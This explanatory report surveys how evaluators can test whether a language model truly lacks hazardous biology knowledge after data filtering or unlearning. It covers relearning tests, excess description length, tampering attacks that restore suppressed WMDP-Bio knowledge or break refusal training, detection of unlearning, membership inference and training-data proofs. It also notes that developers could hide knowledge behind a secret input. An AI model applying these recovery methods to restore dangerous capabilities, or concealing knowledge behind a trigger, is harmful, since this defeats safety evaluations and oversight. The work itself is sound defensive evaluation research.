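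Recovery after very little training can also be convincing evidence that a model still had the knowledge. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakub Łucki and others on a model that scored 29.9% on WMDP-Bio after unlearning with RMU. Fine-tuning on five samples from outside the material to be forgotten raised the score to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. That is a gain of more than 400 questions out of 1,273, and five such samples could hardly have taught the model so many answers.

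Retraining on known facts also avoids the objection that the method may have taught the knowledge afresh, as long as the control model gains little or nothing. The objection still applies to long optimised prompts, optimised changes to activations, and training on the hazardous subject itself.

Feng and colleagues also recommend comparing the length of a text with that of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it word for word. If a 12-token prompt produces a 60-token passage, the ratio of text to prompt is 5. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the prompt can hold at most 180 bits, too few to specify most passages of that length, so the model must have supplied much of the text. A high ratio is strong evidence that the model memorised the passage, but a low one is inconclusive, and the method is useless for a fact as short as a year.

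### Counting the bits a model absorbs

An injection budget needs a unit of measurement. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), Donoway, Joren and colleagues propose one that also accounts for what the model could already do. They want to distinguish elicitation, in which fine-tuning brings out a capability the model already has, from teaching, in which fine-tuning adds one.

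The method records how surprised the model is by each training answer before training on it. For example i, let xᵢ be the question, yᵢ the correct answer and θᵢ₋₁ the weights after training on the earlier examples. The surprise is the loss ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ), the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to yᵢ. With logarithms to base 2, this is the number of bits needed to send the answer to someone who has an identical copy of the model. After n examples, and any further passes through the data, the final weights θ* have an average loss L_test(θ*) on new examples of the same kind. The excess description length is

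EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*), with the sum running from i = 1 to n.

The sum is the total message length needed to send the answers while the model learns. The subtracted term is the length needed to send the same number of new answers with the finished model. The difference estimates how much useful information the model has learned from the data.

The invented example below uses 100 four-option questions. A model that guesses gives each option a probability of 25%, so its loss is 2 bits per answer.

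| Invented case | Cost of the training answers | Final loss on new questions | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed knowledge that returns after 5 examples | 5 × 2 + 95 × 0.3 = 38.5 bits | 0.3 bits | 38.5 − 30 = 8.5 bits |
| A new skill that appears after 60 examples | 60 × 2 + 40 × 0.3 = 132 bits | 0.3 bits | 132 − 30 = 102 bits |
| Unconnected facts that the model never learned | 100 × 2 = 200 bits | 2 bits | 200 − 200 = 0 bits |

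In the first two cases, the model starts at chance and ends with the same loss, so comparing scores before and after could not distinguish them. The EDL is 12 times as high for the new skill. In the last case, the model may memorise all 100 answers, but they don't help it answer new questions. Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected EDL is zero in the corresponding case of random answers.

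EDL therefore means different things for skills and for facts. A high EDL suggests that a skill is new to the model, but for facts chosen to be unconnected, a clearly positive EDL suggests that the knowledge was already there. A rise on the held-out facts suggests the same when a model is retrained on known facts.

According to Donoway and colleagues, the change in EDL as the dataset grows also separates elicitation from teaching. EDL per example falls steadily in elicitation, because a few examples are enough to show the model which of its abilities to use, but it may rise at first in teaching. They explain this with a simple model in which a task has several separate parts and the learner must see each at least once. If examples arrive at random, covering 50 parts takes about 225 examples on average, and the benefit grows as the last gaps close. Learning the answer format can also cause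 an early rise, so they advise scoring only the answer itself.

Donoway and colleagues preview tests on Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models, using arithmetic and reasoning tasks. Teaching a model a skill in advance turned a later teaching task into an elicitation task, which required roughly 10 to 100 times less information. These tests concern skills, and Donoway and colleagues do not mention any on filtered or unlearned models. The public Deep Ignorance models would be a natural place to try the measure.

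EDL could be misleading there for two reasons. It depends on the learning rate and the rest of the training procedure, so it needs reference models, just as a step count does. It also adds up losses from the start of training, and suppression can make those losses enormous. A suppressed model that resists fine-tuning for a while would accumulate a high EDL and could appear to be learning something new.

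### Whether the model could already reach the answer

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the line according to what a model can practically produce with a limited number of attempts. They call this its accessible support. In their account, which borrows the idea of free energy from physics, training that stays close to the original model mostly reweights answers it could already give:

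q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

Here p₀ is the probability of answer y to prompt x before training, q is the probability after training, R is the reward for the answer and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. If a correct answer starts out 1,000 times less likely than a wrong one and β is 1, it becomes the more likely of the two once its reward is higher by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. A score can therefore jump even though the model could already give the right answer occasionally before training.

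Li and Liu describe four situations: the model gives the answer readily, gives it rarely, can reach it only by a chain of unlikely steps, or cannot reach it at all. They conclude that a better score does not by itself show that training created a capability. They suggest first sampling the original model many times to see whether the answer ever appears.

Li and Liu's position paper has no experiments, and its definition of creation doesn't quite fit hazardous knowledge. An unlearned model's weights may still store a fact that the model never produces in any feasible number of samples. Fine-tuning that brought the fact back would count as creation under Li and Liu's definition, but an evaluator judging the content claim would call it recovery.

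### What a sound relearning test requires

An evaluator needs at least one filtered and one unlearned reference model, similar in size and original training to the model under test. Because filtered models can differ so much, the filtered reference should use the kind of filter the developer claims to have used. The evaluator should search for the fastest training settings for each model separately, as *DETER* did, and repeat the runs with the data in a different order. If the developer can supply a pair of smaller models, one made with its filter and one without, these will be better references than public models trained on other text.

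The training data should contain as little as possible of the knowledge being tested. A sensible order is to start with unrelated text, then use independent facts from the subject, and train on the subject in general only if the earlier stages recover nothing. At each stage, the evaluator should record how many examples and tokens the model has received. As a further check, the evaluator can shuffle the training answers. This leaves no real pattern to learn, so the EDL should fall to about zero.

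The evaluator should test the model on specific facts that the training did not supply, using both multiple-choice and written answers. They should record scores before training and after each of the first few steps, because a revival can be over before a later check. If the score on these unseen facts jumps early while the filtered reference stays near chance, the weights very probably held the knowledge.

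A slow rise gives an estimate of how much text and computing power an attacker would need under the settings tested, though a stronger attacker may find faster settings. A slow rise doesn't show that the developer filtered the data.

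## What does access to the weights add?

An evaluator who has the weights can train a model without the limits and safety checks of a fine-tuning API. They can also look for tricks that aren't visible through an API, such as the rescaling that Rosati and colleagues used, and undo them before testing.

Training is only one of the options. The table lists the main ones and how far to trust each outcome.

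| What the evaluator does | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Trains all the weights with any loss | The weights held the knowledge, if the training data could not have supplied it | This training did not bring out any knowledge, though other training might |
| Alters activations while the model runs | The model can use the knowledge once something bypasses the block, if the alteration does not itself carry answers | The search may have missed the right alteration |
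| Prunes the model (sets its least important weights to zero) | Knowledge was suppressed, since deleting weights by a standard rule supplies no facts | Little, because the suppression may lie in weights that survived |
| Reads the intermediate layers | The activations carry information about the answers, or the reading tool has learned the task | The tool may be too simple or may be reading the wrong layer |
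| Compares the model with an earlier checkpoint | The developer changed how the model handles the subject after that point | Later training left the subject alone, as it would in a filtered model or an unprotected one |

Evaluators who have the weights can choose the loss, which makes some new tests possible. For example, an evaluator who suspected that a model had been trained with RMU could train it to keep its activations at ordinary sizes on harmless biology text. This would work against RMU's disturbance of the activations without teaching the model anything hazardous.

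### Eleven attacks on 65 unlearned models

The broadest comparison of prompts with tampering comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to make the conversational version of Llama 3 8B unlearn weapons-related biology. They saved eight versions per method as the unlearning progressed and added one released by another team, for a total of 65 models.

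Five of their attacks changed only the input. Two used gradients to search for effective strings of text, one searched using token probabilities, one had a second language model write and revise the text, and one was a prompt written by hand. The six tampering attacks changed the model:

- shifting the numbers that represent the input tokens
- shifting the activations at layer 5
- pruning 15% of the weights
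- fine-tuning LoRA adapters on Wikipedia text
- fine-tuning LoRA adapters on biology papers
- fine-tuning all the weights on biology papers

Each attack had to work on every question, so it could not succeed by forcing a particular answer to a particular question.

The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio for the version of each method that best combined forgetting with general ability. The last column is a score for the quality of ordinary conversation.

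| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting (circuit breaking) | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM (imitates a model without the knowledge) | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| PB&J (removes directions from the activations) | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |
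| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR (trained against simulated fine-tuning attacks) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Against circuit breaking, the best tampering attack gained 40 points while the best input attack gained 2, so testing with prompts alone would make the method look successful. TAR is the only method that resisted tampering, but the TAR model could barely hold a conversation. Its low score after tampering may mean that the knowledge was gone or that the model was too damaged to use it.

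Che and colleagues say that all the fine-tuning took at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples, so some of the best results may have needed more training. Just one training step on 64 excerpts from papers on harmless biology raised the scores of six of the eight methods by more than 25 points. A gain of 25 points means over 300 more correct answers, and the excerpts came to at most 33,000 tokens, so nearly all of that knowledge must already have been in the weights.

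The experiment had no filtered model as a control, so it doesn't show how much the longer runs on hazardous papers would have taught a model that didn't already know the subject. Tampering raised the original model's score by only a point, but that model already knew the subject and had little to learn from the training.

The distinction between input attacks and tampering also doesn't match the distinction between levels of access. Two of the five input attacks use gradients, so someone with only query access could not have run them directly on the target model, and a third requires token probabilities. Fine-tuning was the most effective form of tampering, and a developer could offer much of it through an API without safety screening. Being able to fine-tune at all therefore probably helps most in recovering suppressed knowledge. Having the weights adds full-parameter training, pruning and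 changes to activations, and it removes the developer's checks.

Fine-tuning also takes less compute. The gradient searches ran text through the model between about 2,500 and 25,600 times, compared with at most 16 times for fine-tuning by the paper's count. An evaluator who fine-tunes therefore has more time to try different settings.

### From tampering to prompts nobody has tried

Evaluators also want to know whether tampering can help them anticipate future jailbreaks. Che and colleagues compared the attacks across all 65 models. On 64 of them, the better of the two attacks that fine-tuned the model on biology papers did at least as well as the best input attack. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a private attack whose details most of the team did not know, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

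The milder forms of tampering better predicted which models were vulnerable. Success with pruning or with fine-tuning on Wikipedia text correlated with the success of the input attacks, including the Institute's. When a statistical model for predicting the worst input attack included tampering results, the correlation between its predictions and the real results rose from 0.77 to 0.83, with four predictors in each case. This improvement is useful but not large.

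Algorithmically similar attacks tended to succeed on the same models, and three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked on the 65 models. An evaluator with limited time therefore learns more from trying one attack of each type than from trying several of the same type.

For a model that customers can only query, a low score after tampering is good evidence that prompts will not extract much. A high score is harder to interpret. The circuit-broken model scored 66% after tampering but no more than 28% under any input attack. Its developer could fairly say that the tampering result overstates what a customer could extract today, but not that the knowledge is gone.

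These findings all come from one set of questions, WMDP-Bio. Successful tampering on WMDP-Bio only weakly predicted results on a different biology test from the Institute, except for pruning and Wikipedia fine-tuning.

### Refusal under tampering in 2026

More recent work has looked for safeguards that survive such attacks. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights against nine attacks. For each pair of model and attack, it automatically searched 40 combinations of settings and chose the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test.

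An automatic grader scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance and quality. All 21 models reached at least 0.74 under their worst attack. Five had extra defences, and TAR again did best, with a worst-attack score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But the TAR model scored about 0.18 on the general test before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. The researchers themselves also applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with as the others.

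Hossain and colleagues tested whether models refuse harmful requests, and they state that they did not study models that are safe because they lack hazardous knowledge. Their results confirm that refusal training gives little protection once a model's weights are published, but they don't show whether a model trained on filtered data could acquire the knowledge it lacks.

### Traces of unlearning in text and in activations

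An evaluator could also look for signs of unlearning without trying to recover any knowledge. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish four models from their unlearned versions. One classifier used the models' answers, and another used the final layer's activations as the models generated those answers.

The researchers unlearned each model with RMU and, separately, with NPO, which trains a model to treat hazardous text as something to avoid. They trained the classifiers on answers to 2,900 hazardous and 2,900 general questions, then tested them on new questions and ordinary chat prompts. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The last two columns give the lowest accuracy over the three types of prompt.

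| Model | RMU, text, hazardous questions | RMU, text, general questions | RMU, text, chat prompts | RMU, activations | NPO, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6% | 53.7% | 50.1% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1% | 76.9% | 65.1% | 98.3% | 99.4% |
| Yi-34B | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% | 99.9% | 98.9% |

NPO was so easy to detect without activations that reading them (at least 99.4%) barely helped. It also damaged the models more broadly, lowering Yi-34B's general knowledge score from 72% to 42%, while RMU lowered it by less than 2 points. Reading activations helped so much with RMU because it changes a few layers and leaves most unrelated answers intact.

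These figures are for single answers, but an evaluator can collect many. Suppose a text classifier is right 67.6% of the time, as it was for Llama on chat prompts, its errors are independent, and it is equally accurate on original and unlearned models. A majority vote over 100 answers would then be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. The advantage of activations is therefore smaller than it appears in the table, except for a model like Zephyr, where the text classifier could not detect unlearning from chat answers, though it could from answers to hazardous questions.

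The need for reference models is a bigger obstacle. Training each classifier required both the original model and its unlearned version. If a developer hands over the original, the evaluator hardly needs the detector, because they can ask that model the hazardous questions. Otherwise the evaluator has to train the detector on other models, with uneven results. Activation classifiers trained on Zephyr, Qwen or Yi were right between 75% and 99% of the time on the other models, but one trained on Llama was right only 49% to 58% of the time.

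None of the reference models was filtered. A classifier whose only labels are "original" and "unlearned" has to give a filtered model one of them, and nobody has measured which one it would assign. A detector would need examples of both filtered and unlearned models, from several model families, to tell them apart. Even a reliable detector would show only what the developer had done, not what hazardous knowledge remains in the weights.

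### Comparing checkpoints

If a developer does provide an earlier checkpoint along with the model's weights, the evaluator can see where in the network the two models differ. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) gave the same inputs to a model before and after unlearning, in five languages. The activations were nearly the same in the first two-thirds of the layers, with a slightly larger change for Chinese, and diverged sharply only in the later layers. The paper concludes that unlearning mainly changed how the model produced its output and left its encoding of the knowledge largely intact. That is plausible, but similar activations don't prove that the model could still retrieve a particular fact.

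The weights can show whether later training has undone an erasure. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that erased content could return even when the erased model was fine-tuned on unrelated material. The researchers measured how the weights changed during erasure and during fine-tuning, then split the fine-tuning change into parts parallel and perpendicular to the erasure change. If the fine-tuning change runs mostly opposite to the erasure change, it has reversed the erasure, whereas if it is mostly perpendicular, the model has reached the knowledge in another way.

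Another method is to look for interpretable differences between two versions of a model. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) trained a tool on the activations of both versions, using about 200 million tokens of general text. The tool breaks the activations into features and estimates whether each one belongs to the first version, the second or both. As the researchers made a model forget more, the features grew weaker. They took this as a sign that unlearning had progressively "suppressed or removed" the features, but an evaluator would need to know which of the two had happened.

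Comparing a model with a similar one, instead of with an earlier version of itself, can fail to reveal that its training data was filtered. OpenAI reduced the amount of biology in the training data of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, but not in that of o4-mini, which has similar general ability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the researchers expected o4-mini to do better on biology tests, but gpt-oss performed about as well as its general ability would predict. This may be because OpenAI removed only some of the biology text.

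### Probes and a filtered genome model

A probe is a simple classifier or formula trained to read an answer from a model's activations. It can miss knowledge that is still recoverable, as Li and colleagues' classifiers did on a model unlearned with RMU. It can also learn the task from its own training examples, and so answer correctly even when the model lacks the knowledge.

Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA sequences instead of English, shows how hard it can be to rule out the second error. Its developers filtered the training data to remove viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests, BioRiskEval, to measure how well this filter worked.

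One test compares a model's ranking of mutations, by their effect on viral proteins, with laboratory measurements. A score of 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Evo 2's own outputs scored 0.034. Wei and colleagues then trained linear probes on 5,600 labelled mutations and tested them on 148,505 others. The best probe scored 0.159, similar to the score of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. They conclude that the knowledge was already present inside Evo 2.

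They also ran the probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with no training on DNA sequences. Evo 2's score was 52.8% higher, which puts Llama's at about 0.10. In a second test, on how severe an infection different strains of a virus cause, the probe learned from only 37 examples. Evo 2 scored 0.46, 77% more than Llama, so Llama scored about 0.26. Llama got more than half of Evo 2's score in both tests without any training on DNA, so the probes must have learned much of the task from the labelled examples.

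Evo 2 may have outperformed Llama because some knowledge about viruses got past the filter, or because the model generalised from other genomes. It may also represent all DNA sequences better, which would give a probe more information to use. The test can't separate these possibilities, so it is weak evidence that the filter leaked. It is better evidence of what someone with the weights and some labelled data could do, which isn't much at present. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, describe the predictions of mutation effects as far too unreliable for practical misuse.

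A probe can also miss information if it is applied to the wrong layers. The probes for severity worked at several layers of Evo 2 but did much worse after layer 28, where the activations suddenly become much larger, so someone who probed only the last few layers would have found little.

When fine-tuning improves Evo 2's predictions, it can be hard to tell whether the model has recovered knowledge it already had or learned something new. After 50 steps of training on related viruses, Evo 2 predicted sequences from a held-out species as well as it predicted harmless DNA. When the researchers held out a whole genus, the level of classification above species, its predictions improved much less in one family of viruses and not significantly in another. This looks more like learning from close relatives than recovering existing knowledge.

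Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned one copy of Evo 2 on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans and, as a control, another copy on viruses that infect only bacteria. They then measured perplexity (how badly a model predicts a sequence) on 12 other human viruses. The median was 3.83 before fine-tuning, 3.73 for the control and 3.55 for the copy trained on human viruses. More than a third of the improvement also appeared in the control, and the difference between the two copies was not statistically significant. The researchers had shortened the length of sequence the model could read, which probably damaged it, so the control's gain may only reflect repair of that damage. On a separate prediction task, the copy trained on human viruses did slightly better than chance and the control did not.

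### Why a negative result is still not proof

Black and colleagues distinguish between tests that "rule in" a harm by finding it and those that "rule out" a harm by showing with enough confidence that it is absent or acceptably unlikely. Most attacks on models can only rule a harm in. As with RTT, ruling one out depends on the test's miss rate.

The results of Che and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often a tampering test misses knowledge that is still in the model. If the test is positive when some attack raises the score by at least 10 points, their main table shows a positive result for seven of the eight unlearning methods and a miss for TAR. Even if those eight were a random sample of all possible methods, the true miss rate could be as high as 47%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an evaluator who started at even odds would be only about 68% confident that the knowledge is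 absent after a negative result, assuming that a filtered model always tests negative. TAR may be an unfair example, because it may have destroyed some of the knowledge along with the model's fluency. But developers don't choose methods at random, and one who wanted to pass the test could pick a method because it resists the known attacks.

The strength of the attack matters as much as the choice of method. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weakened fine-tuning attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Against that attack, Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but against the full attack the score was at least 0.82. Their experiment concerned refusal, but an attack that is too weak could similarly mislead someone testing for hidden knowledge.

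An attack can also be so strong that it damages the model's general abilities. With no limit on this damage, the attack settings that made Qwen3-8B look most harmful cut its general knowledge score from 59% to 18%. A model in that state could score at chance on hazardous questions whether or not its weights contained hazardous knowledge, so the evaluator has to check that the tampered model can still answer harmless questions of similar difficulty.

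Finally, a developer or someone else with access to training could make a model reveal knowledge only when given a secret input, and an evaluator might not find that knowledge even with the weights.

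## What can no test of the finished model show?

An evaluator who overcame all these problems could confirm a developer's claim that a model's weights hold no hazardous knowledge. The evaluator still would not know whether the developer had filtered the training data, because a model can come to lack the same facts in several ways.

### Different histories, same ignorance

The table gives four possible reasons a model doesn't know when the WHO was founded, and what each suggests about a larger model that the same developer might train next.

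| History | Did the developer filter the data? | What to expect of a larger successor |
|---|---|---|
| The developer removed the pages that give the year | Yes | It should lack the fact too, unless the filter missed some pages |
| The developer never collected those pages | No | It may learn the fact if the developer collects more text |
| The model was too small, or trained too briefly, to retain the fact | No | It will probably learn the fact |
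| The developer trained the model to imitate an unlearned one | No | It will learn the fact unless the developer repeats the whole process |

The model's training history therefore matters even when the model does lack the knowledge. A training-data filter also covers facts the evaluator never thought to ask about, whereas a model that was too small to retain one fact may have retained another.

Even a complete reading of the weights might not reveal which examples the model was trained on. Each training step changes the weights by the average of the changes computed from a small batch of examples, so two different batches can produce the same step. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that a trainer can search for substitute examples that produce nearly the same step as the originals, a technique called forging.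 A developer could train on a document, replace it in the training log and still have a log that leads to the same weights, within the small errors that different hardware causes. Thudi and colleagues conclude that auditors can only check the procedure a developer followed, not infer it from the weights.

*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) replies that suitable forgeries are rare. It proves that, under mild conditions, the set of examples matching a given training step to within a tolerance ε shrinks roughly as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions of the data and r is the number of directions in which changing an example hardly affects the step. If d − r were 20 (an illustrative figure), a tolerance ten times tighter would make forgeries about ten billion times rarer. This rarity is a reason to trust a log that an auditor can replay precisely, but it doesn't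 help an evaluator who has only the finished weights.

### Distillation from an unlearned model

The last row of the table describes distillation, in which a "student" model learns to match the token probabilities of a "teacher". Developers often use it to make cheaper models. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested distillation with an unlearned model as the teacher.

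The first model had 100 million weights and was trained on 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean. Korean stood in for hazardous knowledge, so the filtered model used for comparison was trained only on the English half. A second pair of models, with 300 million weights, learned arithmetic, and multiplication and division stood in for hazardous knowledge.

The researchers trained the English-Korean model to match the filtered model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically on both languages. When they fine-tuned it on Korean, it relearned the language much faster than the filtered model did. A student model that started from random weights and learned to match the same outputs relearned Korean at about the filtered model's pace. Since the English-Korean model's outputs were nearly the same as the filtered model's, its advantage must have come from its old weights.

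In the main experiment, the researchers made the teachers by unlearning models with RMU, gradient difference or MaxEnt, which trains a model to assign equal probability to every possible next token in the target text. They distilled each teacher into a student with random starting weights, then fine-tuned the students on the target for 500 steps, using about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the attacker's best result at each point.

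The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the filtered model. How well a student resisted relearning depended on the quality of its teacher. In arithmetic, the teacher unlearned with MaxEnt kept 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and scored 1.3% on the skills targeted for removal. The teacher unlearned with RMU scored 62% and 6.8%, and its student resisted relearning less well than the MaxEnt teacher's student.

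The students trained on the same mixture of text as the original models, including the Korean or multiplication. A developer who claimed to have filtered that material out would be lying, but the relearning test could give almost the same result as for an honest developer. The suppressed models in *DETER* may have kept some of the knowledge, but a distilled student probably never acquired it, so the content claim may well be true even though the history claim is false. A developer also has a practical reason to choose unlearning and distillation over filtering, because the unlearning needs labels for less than 0.01% of the training data, whereas a filter has to judge all of it.

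A cheaper version starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_student = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

Here N is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets how much of the old model to discard. At its strongest setting, the method matched the filtered model's resistance to relearning and used 60–80% of the computing power needed to retrain from scratch.

The evidence for larger models is weaker. For Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about 2 billion weights, the researchers used only 300 million tokens for distillation, equal to 0.015% of its original training text. With α at 0.25, relearning of the WMDP questions slowed, but the MMLU score fell from 55% to 49%. With α at 0.6, which had worked well on the small models, the MMLU score fell to 25%, no better than guessing. The researchers expect developers with more computing power and the original data to do better,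 but have not shown this.

Some other test might still distinguish a student from a filtered model. A student that has copied a MaxEnt teacher should predict text on the target subject poorly even when the prompt contains the answer, so it might fail the open-book test. The study did not test this, and a student with a better teacher might pass.

### Testing whether a document was in the training data

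Membership inference tries to determine directly whether a particular document was in a model's training set. Models tend to predict text they were trained on slightly better than similar text they were not. But some text is easy to predict even without training on it, so the strongest methods train many reference models, some with the document and some without. They then check which group's losses on the document are closer to the tested model's loss.

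In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights each, to measure how well such attacks work. They report the AUC, the probability that a random training document scores higher than a random document from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

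With 128 reference models per test and one pass through a typical amount of data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. It didn't rise or fall steadily with model size, and the largest model scored 0.553. Repeating the training data made the test easier. The AUC for a model with 44 million weights rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the model trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

Methods without reference models need less compute but perform worse. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested them on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights and found that in most settings they barely beat guessing. Duan and colleagues attribute this to models training on huge datasets for only a few passes, and to the unclear boundary between text inside and outside the training set. Other papers had reported an AUC of about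 0.8, but Hayes and colleagues point out that these compared training text with text published later, so the tests may have been detecting differences between older and newer writing.

Results improve when evaluators pool many documents. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) combines evidence from paragraphs into a verdict on a whole document or collection, and reports the first success on pretrained language models. Suppose the scores for training and outside documents follow bell curves of equal width, and the AUC for one document is 0.6. In principle, averaging the scores of 100 independent documents, all inside the training set or all outside it, would raise the AUC to about 0.99. Pooling therefore suits the question of whether a developer filtered out a whole subject. However, the strongest methods need many reference models similar to the tested one,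 and only the developer of a large commercial model could afford to train them.

Whether a document was in the training data is also a different question from whether the model knows a fact in it. A model may train once on a page that gives the WHO's founding year and not retain the year, or it may learn the year from other pages without ever training on that one. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect a training example and how easily they could extract its text from the model. If a hazardous document was in the training set, the filter missed it, but if it was absent, the developer may have removed it or never collected it.

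### Records that would support a filtering claim

Better evidence about history comes from the developer's own records.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The filter's rules and thresholds | What the developer meant to remove | How well the filter worked |
| Miss rate on labelled documents | What share of hazardous text gets through | Whether the labelled documents resemble the rest |
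| Samples of removed text | That the filter ran, and how much harmless text it discarded | What it missed |
| Samples of retained text | Gross failures | Rare misses |
| Data for later training stages | Whether hazardous text came in after the filter | Whether the list is complete |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Whether the model ever had the knowledge, and when it lost it | Why a model that never had it didn't learn it |

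Records of later training stages should also show whether any of the text came from other models. An unfiltered model's answers could add hazardous facts to a filtered model's training data. These records would also reveal distillation from an unlearned model.

A filter with a low miss rate can still leave many hazardous documents in the training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer collects a billion documents, one million of them hazardous. A filter that catches 99% of the hazardous documents leaves 10,000. The model may learn little from these if they are scattered and shallow, but a few thorough reviews of the subject could teach it a lot.

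Reading a random sample of the retained documents would be unlikely to turn up the hazardous ones that the filter missed. Only about one retained document in 99,000 is hazardous, so an evaluator would have to read nearly 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Having experts label a set of hazardous documents and running the filter on those is more efficient, but a small set gives only a rough estimate. If the filter catches 198 out of 200, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. In this example, the number of hazardous documents left could be anywhere from about 1,200 to 36,000.

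The labelled documents must also resemble those in the collection. A filter built from terms in scientific papers may work well on other papers but miss a forum post that describes the same thing in everyday words.

### Searching training data without seeing it

Developers may refuse to hand over training data because it contains private or proprietary text. EleutherAI and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for working with private data, ran a pilot in which an outside evaluator searched a dataset without reading it. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes the procedure:

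1. The evaluator studies mock data with the same structure as the real data but invented contents.
2. The evaluator writes a search program and tests it on the mock data.
3. The developer reviews the program and approves it or asks for changes.
4. The program runs on the real data, and the evaluator receives the results.

The dataset, which EleutherAI hosted privately, held more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web pages, and some came from a collection that the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) had supplied because it was rich in the relevant biology. The evaluator searched for three common, relatively harmless laboratory microbes as stand-ins for dangerous ones, using TF-IDF, a standard method that ranks documents by how often they contain the search terms and gives rare terms more weight.

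| Search term | Precision (share of results that were relevant) | Recall (share of relevant documents found) |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| RSV (a common respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |

The search flagged about 60 documents. EleutherAI inspected them first and released only a summary, so the evaluator never saw the documents themselves.

These recall figures describe the evaluator's search, not a developer's filter. A search with this recall can show that a subject is present, because finding one relevant document is enough, but it is much less useful for showing that the subject is absent. If the influenza search had a 43% chance of missing each document independently, it would miss all of three relevant documents about 8% of the time. Real misses are not independent. Many of the documents missed in the pilot were about products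 and reagents, so a search could overlook every document of one type. The pilot could measure recall only because EleutherAI already knew which documents were relevant.

OpenMined raises the harder problem of how an evaluator can be confident that the program ran as agreed and on the promised data. A dishonest developer could search a cleaned copy of the data and train the model on the original.

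### Proving which data a developer used

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a proof of training data as any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier that particular data produced a set of weights. In principle, the verifier could rerun the training and compare the results. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls this unworkable, partly because developers would probably not reveal their data, weights and settings. It proposes instead that the developer save checkpoints throughout training and the verifier rerun only a few segments between them.

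Replaying segments of training is not enough if the developer trained the model on something else beforehand. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) therefore adds a statistical test of whether the starting weights were random. Choi and colleagues also have the developer commit in advance to the random seed used in training, and have the verifier look for the temporary improvement that models show on text they have just trained on. This improvement is evidence that the developer used the declared text, but it is poor evidence that the developer used nothing else, which is what a filtering claim requires.

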